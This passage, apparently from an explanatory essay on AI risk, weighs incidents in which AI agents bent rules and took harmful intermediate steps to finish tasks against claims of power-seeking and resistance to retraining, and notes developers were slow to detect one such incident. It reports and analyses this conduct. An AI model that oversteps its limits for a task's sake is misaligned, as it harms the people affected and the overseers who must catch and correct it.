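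Other parts of the argument remain untested. The agents bent rules to finish particular tasks, but these incidents don't show a system seeking power for a lasting goal of its own or resisting retraining. They are much stronger evidence that a task can lead an AI to take harmful intermediate steps than that an AI would try to preserve itself indefinitely. No one has yet had to correct a system that is generally more capable than the people correcting it, so we don't know whether current methods would work on one.

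Developers have kept the ability to shut down the agents and change later models, as LeCun expected, but they have been slow to notice failures. Anthropic didn't find its earliest incident, from January 2026, until August, when it was gathering records for METR's outside investigation.
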